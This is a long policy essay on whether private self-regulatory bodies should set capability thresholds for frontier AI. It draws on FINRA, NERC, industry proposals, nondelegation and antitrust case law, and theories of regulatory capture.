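The SEC gained this much control over several decades. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 largely left the stock exchanges to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended self-regulation to dealers outside the exchanges and led to FINRA's predecessor. In 1975 Congress made more exchange rules and disciplinary decisions subject to SEC approval or review. It also gave the SEC more power to change the exchanges' rules, write its own rules and enforce federal law directly.

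The Cato Institute expects an AI self-regulator to follow the same path and gradually acquire the approvals and delays it was meant to avoid. That seems likely if the body can keep products off the market. The delay is easier to justify when a supervisor is reviewing where the threshold lies, since that is the main reason to have a supervisor. Reviewing every new test question as well will slow the body down for little benefit.

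### How NERC's standards became binding

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) shows what can happen when an industry body has standards but no power to enforce them. Utilities founded it as a voluntary council in 1968, three years after a blackout across the northeastern United States. On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees, a software failure kept the operators from noticing, and the outage spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. A joint American and Canadian task force found that companies involved had violated NERC's standards, but NERC could not fine them. The task force's first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties for violations.

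Congress did so in 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose NERC as the national reliability organization in 2006, and the first 83 standards became binding in June 2007, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The voluntary body became a regulator only after a disaster, and the change still took almost four years.

To write a standard, NERC appoints a drafting team of industry experts and publishes the team's draft for comment. Utilities, generating companies, large customers and others then vote in separate groups, weighted so that a group cannot win just by registering more voters. If the draft gets two-thirds of the weighted vote, it goes to NERC's independent board and then to FERC, which can approve it or send it back but cannot rewrite it. The SEC, by contrast, can add to or delete from an SRO's rules itself. Thomas points out that FERC can order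 NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject but cannot impose consequences if NERC's response is inadequate.

NERC also has experience with thresholds. Its first mandatory cybersecurity standards applied to "critical" assets, and each utility chose its own method for identifying them. In 2009 NERC's chief security officer wrote to the industry that only 29 percent of the generation owners and operators that responded to a survey had identified even one critical asset. Some of the rest were no doubt too small to matter, but the low figure worried him. NERC replaced the utilities' methods with fixed criteria, such as generating capacity of 1,500 megawatts at a single site. One version was superseded and the transition was long, so utilities did not have to comply until July 2016, seven years after the letter.

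The state AI laws also let large developers define their own capability thresholds, and NERC's experience is a reason to expect that some will define them narrowly. That experience also suggests that an industry ballot is too slow for a number that needs to be revised every year.

### The proposals for an AI self-regulator

Thomas first proposed a supervised SRO in April 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a framework for federal AI governance in June, and Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his essay in July. According to Thomas, Bloomberg reported days later that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator modeled on FINRA that would report to the SEC.

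Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) calls its body a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO). A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. Google considers a count of training operations both too broad and too narrow as a measure of risk, but would accept a threshold of 10^26 operations at first. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) "or the FARO" would then promptly write a standard based on whether a model can meaningfully assist cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Who writes it matters because NIST is a public agency, whereas a FARO would be deciding which companies have to belong to it.

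Until the FARO has standards of its own, each developer would publish a framework with its own risk thresholds, and outside auditors would check once a year whether the company had followed it. A company with loose thresholds could pass these audits, a weakness they would share with those under the White House Accord. The company could respond to the findings before the auditor finalized the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence.

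In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis would count any model that reached certain scores on the body's own benchmarks as "Frontier-class", with no compute threshold. This would cover the test case, an efficient model that passes the hacking benchmark, whatever its training compute. The body would at first develop its evaluations in consultation with the leading developers and later write its own held-out tests. It could also coordinate a slowdown among those developers if the danger were serious enough.

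The quarterly updates that Hassabis suggests would be hard to combine with approval on the SEC's timetable. If the supervisor took 240 days to review each update, two more would arrive before it had finished the first. The supervisor could instead approve the level of capability and the method for linking old tests to new ones, and let the body replace saturated tasks without its approval. Any change in the level would go back to the supervisor.

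Thomas's design would cover anyone maintaining a model trained with at least 10^26 operations, and the supervisor could also designate companies that had clearly structured themselves to avoid coverage. Covered models, including those a developer uses only internally, would have to pass safety tests. The SRO would examine developers and impose lighter penalties such as extra testing, while the supervisor would handle suspensions and large fines. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no vote. Because the supervisor would control the threshold, the two developers in the test case could argue against the change but could not vote it down.

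The proposals also differ on who should supervise. Google suggests the Commerce, Treasury or Energy departments. Thomas thinks the SEC lacks the technical expertise and the security clearances to judge cyber or biological tests, and would instead build up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Gadinis argues for independent standard-setting and auditing rather than a regulator that the White House controls.

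The Cato Institute would divide the work among several private bodies, each supervised by an agency that knows its field. One for cybersecurity might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, and one for biology to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would define the capability thresholds and set a minimum standard of evaluation for all the bodies. An agency would either issue any order to disclose information, stop a release or leave the market, or review the order before it took effect.

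This would suit a model that only designs proteins, since it would not have to undergo irrelevant tests. But a general-purpose model can assist both hackers and biologists, so its developer would have to give several bodies access before release, and each would need protection against theft. It is also unclear which existing agency would supervise tests for a model's escape from human control. The proposal's best feature is that it leaves the threshold itself to one public office while private bodies compete over methods of testing.

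### Competing licensed regulators

Hadfield and Clark's proposal for regulatory markets takes competition further. Every covered company must buy the services of a licensed private regulator but can choose which one. The regulators compete on price and on how well their methods work. The government sets the outcomes they must achieve, checks whether they do, and can revoke their licenses. England and Wales have a similar system for lawyers, in which a public board oversees several approved regulators and some legal businesses can choose between them.

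In the test case, one regulator could become stricter by lowering its threshold, and the two developers could then move to another that has not. Unless the government catches the lax regulator, the strict one loses customers because of its strictness. Hadfield and Clark answer this race-to-the-bottom objection with government oversight of the regulators. But the government needs something to measure, and when disasters are rare, their occurrence is a poor guide to how well a regulator is working.

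Suppose the government tolerates a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a given model contributes to a catastrophe, and a lax regulator supervises 20 models that each carry five times that risk. The chance of no catastrophe over five years is 0.995^100, or about 61 percent, so the regulator will probably look fine. The government would have to judge it by test results instead, and so would need to choose the tests and the cut-off. For catastrophic risks, the "outcome" that the government sets therefore becomes an evaluation threshold, and the regulators mostly compete over how to test for it.

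How the government pays the regulators also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines this using evolutionary game theory, in which more successful strategies displace others. It warns against "bounty incentives", which reward a regulator only for catching unsafe behavior. AI companies learn how closely each regulator checks and adjust to it. The paper recommends "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays the regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed something it should have caught.

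A simplified version with made-up numbers shows why. Let a thorough examination cost a regulator $2 million more than a lax one, and let companies behave safely under thorough regulators and unsafely under lax ones. With a bounty of $5 million per catch, the thorough regulator catches nobody, because its customers behave, and it is out $2 million. The lax regulator catches nobody either and keeps its money. Now let the government pay $5 million by default and withhold it if it discovers a miss, which happens with probability q. The thorough regulator nets $3 million and the lax one expects 5(1 − q) million. Being thorough pays better when

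5 − 2 > 5(1 − q), which means q > 0.4.

The government therefore has to uncover at least 40 percent of what lax regulators miss. If being lax also attracts $1 million in extra fees from developers, the figure rises to 60 percent. Bigger payments can compensate for weak detection. With a payment of $20 million and no extra fees, uncovering 10 percent is enough. Some detection is still necessary, so this form also needs a government that can test models itself.

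Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies by their spending, would make participation optional. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that developers certified by a government-authorized private body be protected from tort liability (being sued for damages) when customers misuse their models. This gives companies a reason to join without a mandate, especially if they expect to be sued, but a developer that thinks lawsuits unlikely could stay out. Someone harmed by the misuse of a certified model could also lose the ability to recover damages from its developer. If the certifier had set its threshold too high, the public would have neither the precautions that a lower threshold would have required nor compensation from the developer.

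An early version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, contained a similar bargain. It would have let the state's attorney general designate private certifiers and given certified developers a defense in lawsuits over injury or property damage. California enacted SB 813 in 2026 as a framework for independent verification organizations that can assess AI models for safety and risk, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Verification alone gives developers much less reason to participate than a legal defense does, since they gain little from a certificate unless customers, insurers or another law require one.

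### Public rules with private evaluators

The government can set the threshold itself and use private organizations only to check who has crossed it. Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028. California's AB 1405, signed in 2026 along with SB 813, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that go further, Random Lengths News reports. The recommendations, which are not law, would have the state rather than the companies set baseline standards for all AI companies, and have independent evaluators test models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Hadfield was among the experts who advised on the report, and its division of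 labor resembles the one she proposes.

At the federal level, Anthropic is the main developer that has favored something close to this. TechCentral reports that Dario Amodei modeled his proposed agency on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. According to Thomas, the company's white paper would define a frontier developer by a combination of financial measures, not by compute alone. Its leaked draft bill fits this form because it relied on outside evaluators.

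In the test case, how quickly the number can change depends on whether the legislature has reserved that power for itself. California's legislature has, so even an urgent change needs a bill. If a statute let an agency change the number after a short public comment period, the change might take a few months, although a lawsuit could delay it.

If the public rule left the harness or the number of attempts open, private evaluators would keep some influence over which models crossed the threshold, and developers would soon find out which evaluators' tests produced low scores. The rule therefore has to specify the testing protocol along with the score.

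This form and an SRO like Thomas's treat the threshold itself in much the same way, since a public agency sets the number in both. They differ in who writes the safety rules that apply above it. The SRO has the stronger case for writing those rules, because industry knowledge may well be worth the added risk of capture there.

### The body the companies are building

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early 2027. The tentative name is the Standards Authority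 for Frontier AI. By early December there was no public report of a launch.

The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, as Stan recounts in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, adds that the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

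The planned body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. Li reports that it would also write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. It would therefore control the threshold. The working group had not settled who could join, whether the body would run tests itself, or how it would divide the work with CAISI. The group did not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models, although later rounds might if their models became capable enough.

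Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reports. He said AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over who writes them and whose interests they protect. A threshold that exempts smaller developers would answer part of this complaint by sparing them the cost of compliance. But exempt developers would have no say in a rule that might cover them a year later, and they might have to seek the body's approval anyway if big customers came to expect it.

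The companies modeled the body on FINRA, but without a supervisor it would lack what makes FINRA's rules binding. Nobody outside the body could reject a threshold, and Stan notes that its enforcement powers remain undefined. In the test case, its staff might find the efficient model quickly and propose the right number. If the two developers then refused it, the body could expel them or publish their names, but they could keep selling their models. NERC was in much the same position before 2003. A new body could still publish its votes and the evidence behind each threshold from the start, so that a future supervisor has a record to examine in case a government later gives the body more authority.

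## Giving a private threshold legal force

If the Standards Authority for Frontier AI published a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations in spring 2027, no developer would have to obey it. A government can attach legal consequences to such a threshold in at least five ways, which differ in whether a later private revision takes effect immediately or only after an official or a legislature acts.

### Five routes from a private number to a legal duty

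Under the model FINRA and NERC use, a government agency must approve each rule and any substantive revision to it, so a threshold could change only as fast as the agency approves revisions.

A law can also refer to a private standard, as building codes refer to the National Electrical Code, which a private association writes. Such laws usually refer to one edition. When a federal agency incorporates a private standard into a regulation, only the edition it names is binding, and the agency has to amend the regulation to adopt a newer one. Some federal workplace safety rules still cite editions from the 1960s. A legislature could instead refer to whatever threshold a private body has most recently published, so that revisions bind automatically. But courts in several states have rejected laws that adopted a private body's future revisions, because no public official had considered the new text.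 In accounting, the compromise is that the SEC recognizes the standards of the private Financial Accounting Standards Board and lets revisions apply without voting on each one, but can override them.

A third option is to presume that anyone who follows the standard complies with the law. The EU does this for harmonised standards, such as those CEN and CENELEC are writing for the AI Act. A new edition carries the presumption only once the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal, so a revision again needs a public act to gain legal force.

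Dean Ball proposes protecting certified developers from liability in lawsuits. A certifier could then apply a revised threshold to its next certificate without outside approval, unless the statute required it. Even without a statute granting this protection, a court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care can consider what the industry's standard required, including the latest revision. But the court need not treat meeting that standard as sufficient. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though tug owners did not generally supply them. Meeting a threshold that the whole industry had set too high would help a developer in court but might not protect it from liability.

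Finally, the government can refuse to buy from developers that ignore the threshold. Thomas suggests making compliance with SRO standards a condition of federal procurement once CAISI, the federal office that evaluates frontier models, has approved them. A contract normally fixes the version of the standards that applies, so a revision affects existing contracts only if their terms provide for updates. A developer with little government business could ignore the condition, and a later president could drop it. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider "presidential regulation" such as June's export controls less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. Procurement conditions have much the same weaknesses.

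Unlike a binding SRO, procurement has the advantage of needing no new statute. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and may get some Republican support for AI rules. But the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) expects such rules to be hard to pass, partly because President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

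### What American courts require of a supervisor

The private nondelegation doctrine limits how much power the federal government can give a private body. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), the body may help only if it works under an agency with authority over its work.

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that made wage and hour agreements between the largest coal producers and their workers binding on smaller producers. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it let private businesses regulate their own competitors. If Congress made a threshold chosen by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google binding on every developer, it would come close to repeating this arrangement.

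Congress tried again, and the Court upheld the new version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). Boards of producers still proposed minimum coal prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

The supervision does not have to be strict. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidizes telecommunications services. A private nonprofit projects the fund's expenses, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the projections to set the charge on carriers. The challengers objected that the FCC rubber-stamps the nonprofit's work. The Court replied that it is enough if nothing takes effect without the agency's agreement, "regardless of how freely given".

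### The horseracing cases and Alpine

The closest recent precedent for an AI SRO is the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private corporation that writes national rules on doping and racetrack safety under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Under the original 2020 statute, the FTC had to approve any proposed rule that was consistent with the statute and with previously approved rules, even if it disagreed with the policy. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC answered that it had no power to question the Authority's choice. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held this arrangement unconstitutional in 2022.

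An AI statute could have the same flaw if it required an SRO to cover "frontier" models and let the supervisor check only whether a threshold fits that word. Thresholds of 10^26 and 10^27 would both pass, so the SRO alone would choose between them.

Congress responded by letting the FTC repeal, add to or modify the Authority's rules, in language borrowed from the statute behind FINRA. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Duncan (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit that this solved the rulemaking problem, even though the Authority still drafts every rule. The challengers objected that a bad rule might take effect before the FTC could change it. Duncan replied that the FTC has 60 days to consider a proposal and can postpone a rule's effective date. The Sixth Circuit, which includes Kentucky and Ohio, also accepts the amended rulemaking system. A private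 body can therefore draft a threshold in both circuits, provided the agency supervising it can change the threshold for policy reasons.

The Fifth Circuit also rejected a claim that the Authority let self-interested people regulate their competitors. The trial court had found that the challengers failed to show that the Authority's directors had such financial interests. An AI board with a majority of developers would be much easier to attack on this ground, so a majority of independent governors would also help protect the board in court.

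The two courts disagree about enforcement. The Authority can issue subpoenas, conduct searches, impose fines and seek injunctions without the FTC's permission. Its penalties take effect immediately unless an administrative judge or the FTC suspends them. The Fifth Circuit held that FTC review at the end of this process is not enough, partly because a company might settle before reaching it. The Sixth Circuit upheld the system in December 2025, as Courthouse News reported. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court reasoned that the FTC can review sanctions and could make a rule requiring the Authority to get permission before it brings a case.

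The Supreme Court has intervened twice without settling the question. It temporarily suspended an earlier Fifth Circuit ruling in October 2024, according to Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket*. In June 2025 it told three appeals courts to reconsider their decisions in light of *Consumers' Research*. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits reached the same conclusions again, and the Eighth had not ruled by June 2026, according to Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*. Parties in both decided cases have asked the Supreme Court for review, and the federal government wants it to take the Fifth Circuit case. The petitions were pending in early September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

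*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) concerned a more severe penalty. FINRA accused Alpine, a brokerage firm, of violating an earlier order to stop misconduct, and sought to expel it through an expedited process. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the SEC reviewed the merits. Expulsion could put Alpine out of business before a later review could help it. The court let the rest of FINRA's proceeding continue. By the same reasoning, an AI SRO could test a model and recommend that its developer hold it back, but an order keeping the model off the market would probably need the supervisor's review before taking effect.

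A separate objection is about who appoints the people in charge. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president, a department head or a court must appoint anyone who holds a continuing position with significant federal authority. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that FINRA enforces federal law without any properly appointed officers. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument in the horseracing case because it considered the Authority private. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that the Supreme Court should look instead at how much government power the directors hold.

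If the Court agreed, an AI SRO could lose much of its independence from politics. Thomas notes that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas would let only the SRO's board remove its own members. The government cannot appoint most of the board and still call the SRO private, because courts treat such appointments as a sign that a body is part of the government. Thomas's proposal to let the supervisor set the threshold avoids most of this problem for the threshold, but not for the SRO's other rules.

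### Frazier's dilemma

Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law sees a serious argument for delegating AI regulation to private experts but warns that its supporters may overlook constitutional barriers, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). According to the Cato Institute, a loosely supervised private body may use public power without answering to the public, while tight supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

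The effect of delay on a compute threshold is easy to estimate. Suppose an SRO proposes the correct threshold for a fixed capability, and algorithms keep improving while the supervisor reviews the proposal. The table shows how far above the correct level the threshold will be when it takes effect.

| Review time | Existing example | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency rises sixfold each year |
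|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | FCC's default approval of the telecommunications fund's projections | 4% | 7% |
| 60 days | FTC's deadline for horseracing rules | 20% | 34% |
| 240 days | SEC's limit once it opens formal proceedings | 106% | 225% |

If the yearly gain is threefold, a 60-day review produces an error of 20 percent, only slightly more than the 16 percent gap between the two estimates of Llama 3.1's training compute. Supervision can be faster. The telecommunications nonprofit updates its projections every quarter, and the FCC's rules treat them as approved if the agency does not act within 14 days. Because the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement, the Constitution probably does not rule out the quarterly updates that Hassabis suggests.

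The comparison is limited because the nonprofit's projections are mostly arithmetic under a policy that the FCC chose, while an AI threshold can involve a choice about how much risk to accept. A court might therefore expect more of the supervisor. To meet that expectation, the supervisor could adopt the threshold's purpose and formula through a full public process, then check each new number against them.

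In practice, approval can satisfy a court without protecting anyone, because an official can lawfully approve a threshold after barely reviewing it. Rerunning some of the SRO's tests takes longer, and the delay depends mainly on the supervisor's staff and computers. The trade-off between speed and supervision in setting thresholds therefore seems to depend more on resources than on constitutional law.

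The dilemma is harder to escape when a regulator wants to stop a release. The developer loses money each day it waits, but if the model is released during the appeal, the harm may happen before the appeal is decided. The Cato Institute proposes matching the procedure to the severity of the decision. Technical standards could change continuously, and routine audits could follow fixed protocols. A developer with a minor deficiency would get a provisional certificate and a deadline to fix it. A decision to block deployment would get the fullest procedure, in which the agency would have a deadline for its review and the developer could appeal to a designated federal court.

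Under this proposal, Congress would also decide in advance whether a developer could release a model with temporary safeguards during an appeal. Allowing this seems reasonable for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw it. It makes little sense for an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep.

A deadline also needs a rule for what happens if the supervisor misses it. Neither automatic approval nor keeping the old threshold is safe, so Congress could put a fallback formula in the statute. Because Congress would have chosen the formula, using it would not give the SRO unsupervised power.

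Starting with a voluntary body would postpone most of these questions. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* favors this approach and notes that Congress did not generally require broker-dealers to join an SRO until 1983. According to the article, the constitutional issue becomes serious when membership is compulsory. The article also warns that an AI body might have only a handful of members, compared with more than 3,200 at FINRA, and argues that those members should not control who is covered.

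### European limits on delegation

The European Court of Justice set its main limit on delegation in *Meroni* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let two private-law bodies run a system of levies and subsidies for scrap metal. The Court held that the Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers, subject to strict review against objective criteria. Delegating wide discretion would have given responsibility for policy to people the treaties had not entrusted with it.

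Under this test, the Commission could probably let a private body calculate a threshold from a published formula, but it could not let that body decide whether the threshold should follow a fixed capability or the leading companies. The AI Act also gives the Commission the power to amend the 10^25 figure, so a private body could only advise it on changes.

Harmonised standards give private drafters more influence because companies do not have to follow them and the Commission decides whether to cite them. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued a supplier over stone fill that had swollen and damaged a youth center in Dublin. The Court held that it could interpret the harmonised standard for the fill, even though a private organization had written it, because a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law once the Commission publishes its reference. It emphasized that the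 Commission requests and monitors the drafting. Industry groups have since complained that the Commission checks standards more closely and takes longer to cite them, which is a European version of Frazier's dilemma.

Two nonprofits asked the European Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards on toy safety. The Commission refused, partly because of the standards organizations' copyright. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know* (2024), the Court of Justice annulled the refusal, ruling that people's interest in knowing the law overrode the reasons for withholding the standards.

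If a harmonised standard for an evaluation threshold included held-out test tasks, the Commission might have to disclose them, and developers could then train on them. The standard could specify the cut-off and the testing protocol but leave the tasks in a separate collection. The Court has not decided whether that would protect the tasks from disclosure, and a developer that failed the test would want to see them.

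### Why agreeing on a threshold or a pause can break competition law

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Violations can bring triple damages and criminal penalties. Courts usually weigh a joint safety standard's benefits against its harm to competition. An agreement among rivals to stop training or selling models is riskier because it limits output, and courts often condemn such agreements without detailed analysis. A company that pauses alone, as OpenAI did in August, avoids this problem.

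Good intentions may not protect companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous. AI companies that defended an agreement to pause by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. Standards bodies have no general immunity either, as the Court made clear in *Hydrolevel* (1982) and *Allied Tube* (1988).

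A common threshold can also limit competition over safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. The companies had used technical meetings to agree on the size of the tanks for a cleaning fluid, among other things. AI developers could face the same objection if they agreed that none of them would apply strict safeguards below a certain capability level.

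Government supervision reduces the antitrust risk. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private wire connections to a dealer without giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court applied antitrust law because the SEC had no power to review that decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court held that the exchange's fixed commissions were immune from antitrust law because the SEC had authority over them and had actively reviewed them. The Standards Authority that the three companies are planning would have no government oversight, so its situation would be closer to *Silver*.

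State backing alone would not give a standard-setting body antitrust immunity. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court denied immunity to a state board that had driven out cheaper teeth-whitening services, because practicing dentists controlled the board and the state did not actively supervise it. A state-backed AI body run by developers would need state officials who reviewed its decisions and could reject them.

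Thomas proposes that Congress create an antitrust exception for safety coordination. Members could then share test results, agree on thresholds and perhaps coordinate a pause. If the exception covered anything the companies called safety, they could also use it to keep out rivals or delay cheaper products. Congress could limit the exception to decisions the supervisor had approved, and require records of the meetings.

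Thomas suggests that, until Congress acts, the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. The president must first find that there may be a direct threat to national defense or preparedness. The attorney general must also find that the agreement's purpose could not reasonably be achieved with less harm to competition. Companies then have a defense against antitrust claims for actions within the agreement. The agreement lasts up to five years unless the government renews it. It would not bind developers that refused to sign, so the government would still need procurement conditions or a statute to pressure them.

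## How regulated companies capture a threshold

When a standards body changes a threshold in the industry's favor, capture is only one possible explanation. The companies may have supplied good evidence, the body may have made an honest mistake, or experts with nothing to gain may think the new figure is right. Anyone who claims that the change resulted from capture has to rule out the other explanations.

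### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as the result or process by which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's interests, through the industry's own intent and action. They ask three things of anyone who alleges it:

- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to show it to be wrong
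- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's
- evidence that the industry deliberately pushed for the shift, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

A benefit to the industry is not enough to show capture, because it can also come from coincidence, error or a rule that serves the public well. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard of proof may miss some real capture, but they think false diagnoses are far more common.

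*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more broadly, as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, whether or not anyone intended it. An engineer on loan from a developer, for example, might sincerely favor a high threshold because everyone at her company does. Her advice could lead to capture under this definition. Under the narrower one, the company would also have to have used her position to get that result. The broader definition is more useful for designing a standard-setting body, because the body's safeguards must also work against sincere bias, but the narrower one is fairer for accusing a body of wrongdoing.

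Both definitions depend on what the public interest is, and people disagree about that. When Wei and colleagues asked experts for the goals of AI regulation, they got 14 different answers. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking for the public interest in statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. But the EU's AI Act does not specify whether its threshold should follow a fixed capability or the leading companies, so an official could move the threshold either way and claim to be following the law.

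A voluntary body is guided only by its own charter, which the companies may also write. Gondwe (2026) points out in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* that Google wants its proposed regulator to balance safety against "speed to market in a global race". If the charter included that goal, the body could count a higher threshold as a success.

The table lists evidence that would help to explain a change that companies wanted.

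| Explanation | What the evidence would show |
|---|---|
| Legitimate influence | The companies supplied data that outsiders can reproduce, and the new figure fits the stated purpose |
| Honest error | The body relied on a wrong estimate and corrects the figure once someone points this out, even if the companies object |
| Expert agreement | Experts with no ties to the companies, working separately, arrive at about the same figure |
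| Capture | The figure departs from the stated purpose, the companies pushed for it, and the body would probably have chosen another without them |

A series of decisions reveals more about capture than a single one. If honest errors were equally likely to help or hurt the industry, five in a row would all help it only about 3 percent of the time (0.5^5). But a body that revises its threshold once a year needs five years to make five errors, and they may all have the same innocent cause, such as a wrong estimate of algorithmic progress. Drafts, comments and records of who proposed each figure can provide evidence much sooner.

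Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if it reduces a rule's benefits but still leaves the public better off than with no rule. They call it strong if the public would be better off with no rule, or with a new rule and a new agency. A threshold of 3 × 10^26 that should be 10^26 is probably weak capture, since it still covers the largest models. The same threshold could leave the public worse off if a federal law set it and overrode stricter state laws.

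### Three accounts of how companies gain influence

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry generally obtains its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). Politicians supply favorable rules in exchange for the industry's votes and money. The industry usually outbids the public because each company has far more at stake than each citizen. Suppose an exemption saves two developers $50 million each and costs 300 million people 50 cents each in added risk. The public loses $150 million and the developers gain $100 million, but few people will go to a hearing to save 50 cents.

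Companies would offer a private standards body different things than they offer politicians, because it has no elections to win. They could offer fees, access to their models and future jobs for its staff.

Stigler also thought researchers could infer a rule's true purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss reject this because almost any rule redistributes income, so a researcher who looks for winners will find some.

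The legal scholar Wendy Wagner's 2010 account of capture centers on information. An American agency has to consider the comments it receives on a proposed rule, however long and technical they are, so companies can gain control over the result by sending more than the agency or any public interest group can process. Wei and colleagues call this information overload. They distinguish it from information management, in which companies withhold facts or share only the convenient ones. Experts raised information management in nine of the study's 17 interviews and overload in only one. Withholding seems the bigger danger for AI thresholds, because developers hold most of the evidence about their own models.

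James Kwak, a law professor, studied how regulators come to share an industry's outlook, which he calls cultural capture. This can happen without anyone offering a bribe or hiding a fact. According to ProMarket's summary of his account of financial regulation before the 2008 crisis, regulators are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, or people they know socially.

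Cultural capture is very hard to prove. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, says the hard part was telling it apart from ordinary ideology. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, adds that regulatory decisions always have more than one sufficient cause, and that data on regulators' social ties are hard to find. In seven interviews, experts told Wei and colleagues that status gives the AI industry influence over policy. None suggested that American regulators identify with the industry as Kwak describes in finance. But they were talking about public officials. A private body that hired most of its engineers from AI developers would be more exposed to cultural capture.

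### Capture can make a threshold too strict

Most of the experts in those interviews worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none at all. But companies can also gain from rules that are too strict. The economist Hayne Leland showed in 1979 how this can happen when buyers cannot judge quality for themselves. A minimum standard can then help buyers by removing bad sellers. But a profession that sets its own minimum may set it too high, because a higher minimum leaves fewer sellers, who can then charge more.

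A low compute threshold can have the same effect. Suppose the duties it triggers cost every covered developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, and 10 percent for one that earns $200 million. The large developer might accept the cost, or even lobby for the threshold, if the duties held back smaller rivals. It could also get its existing practices written into the rule. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want such a rule because it costs them little extra and forces competitors to match them.

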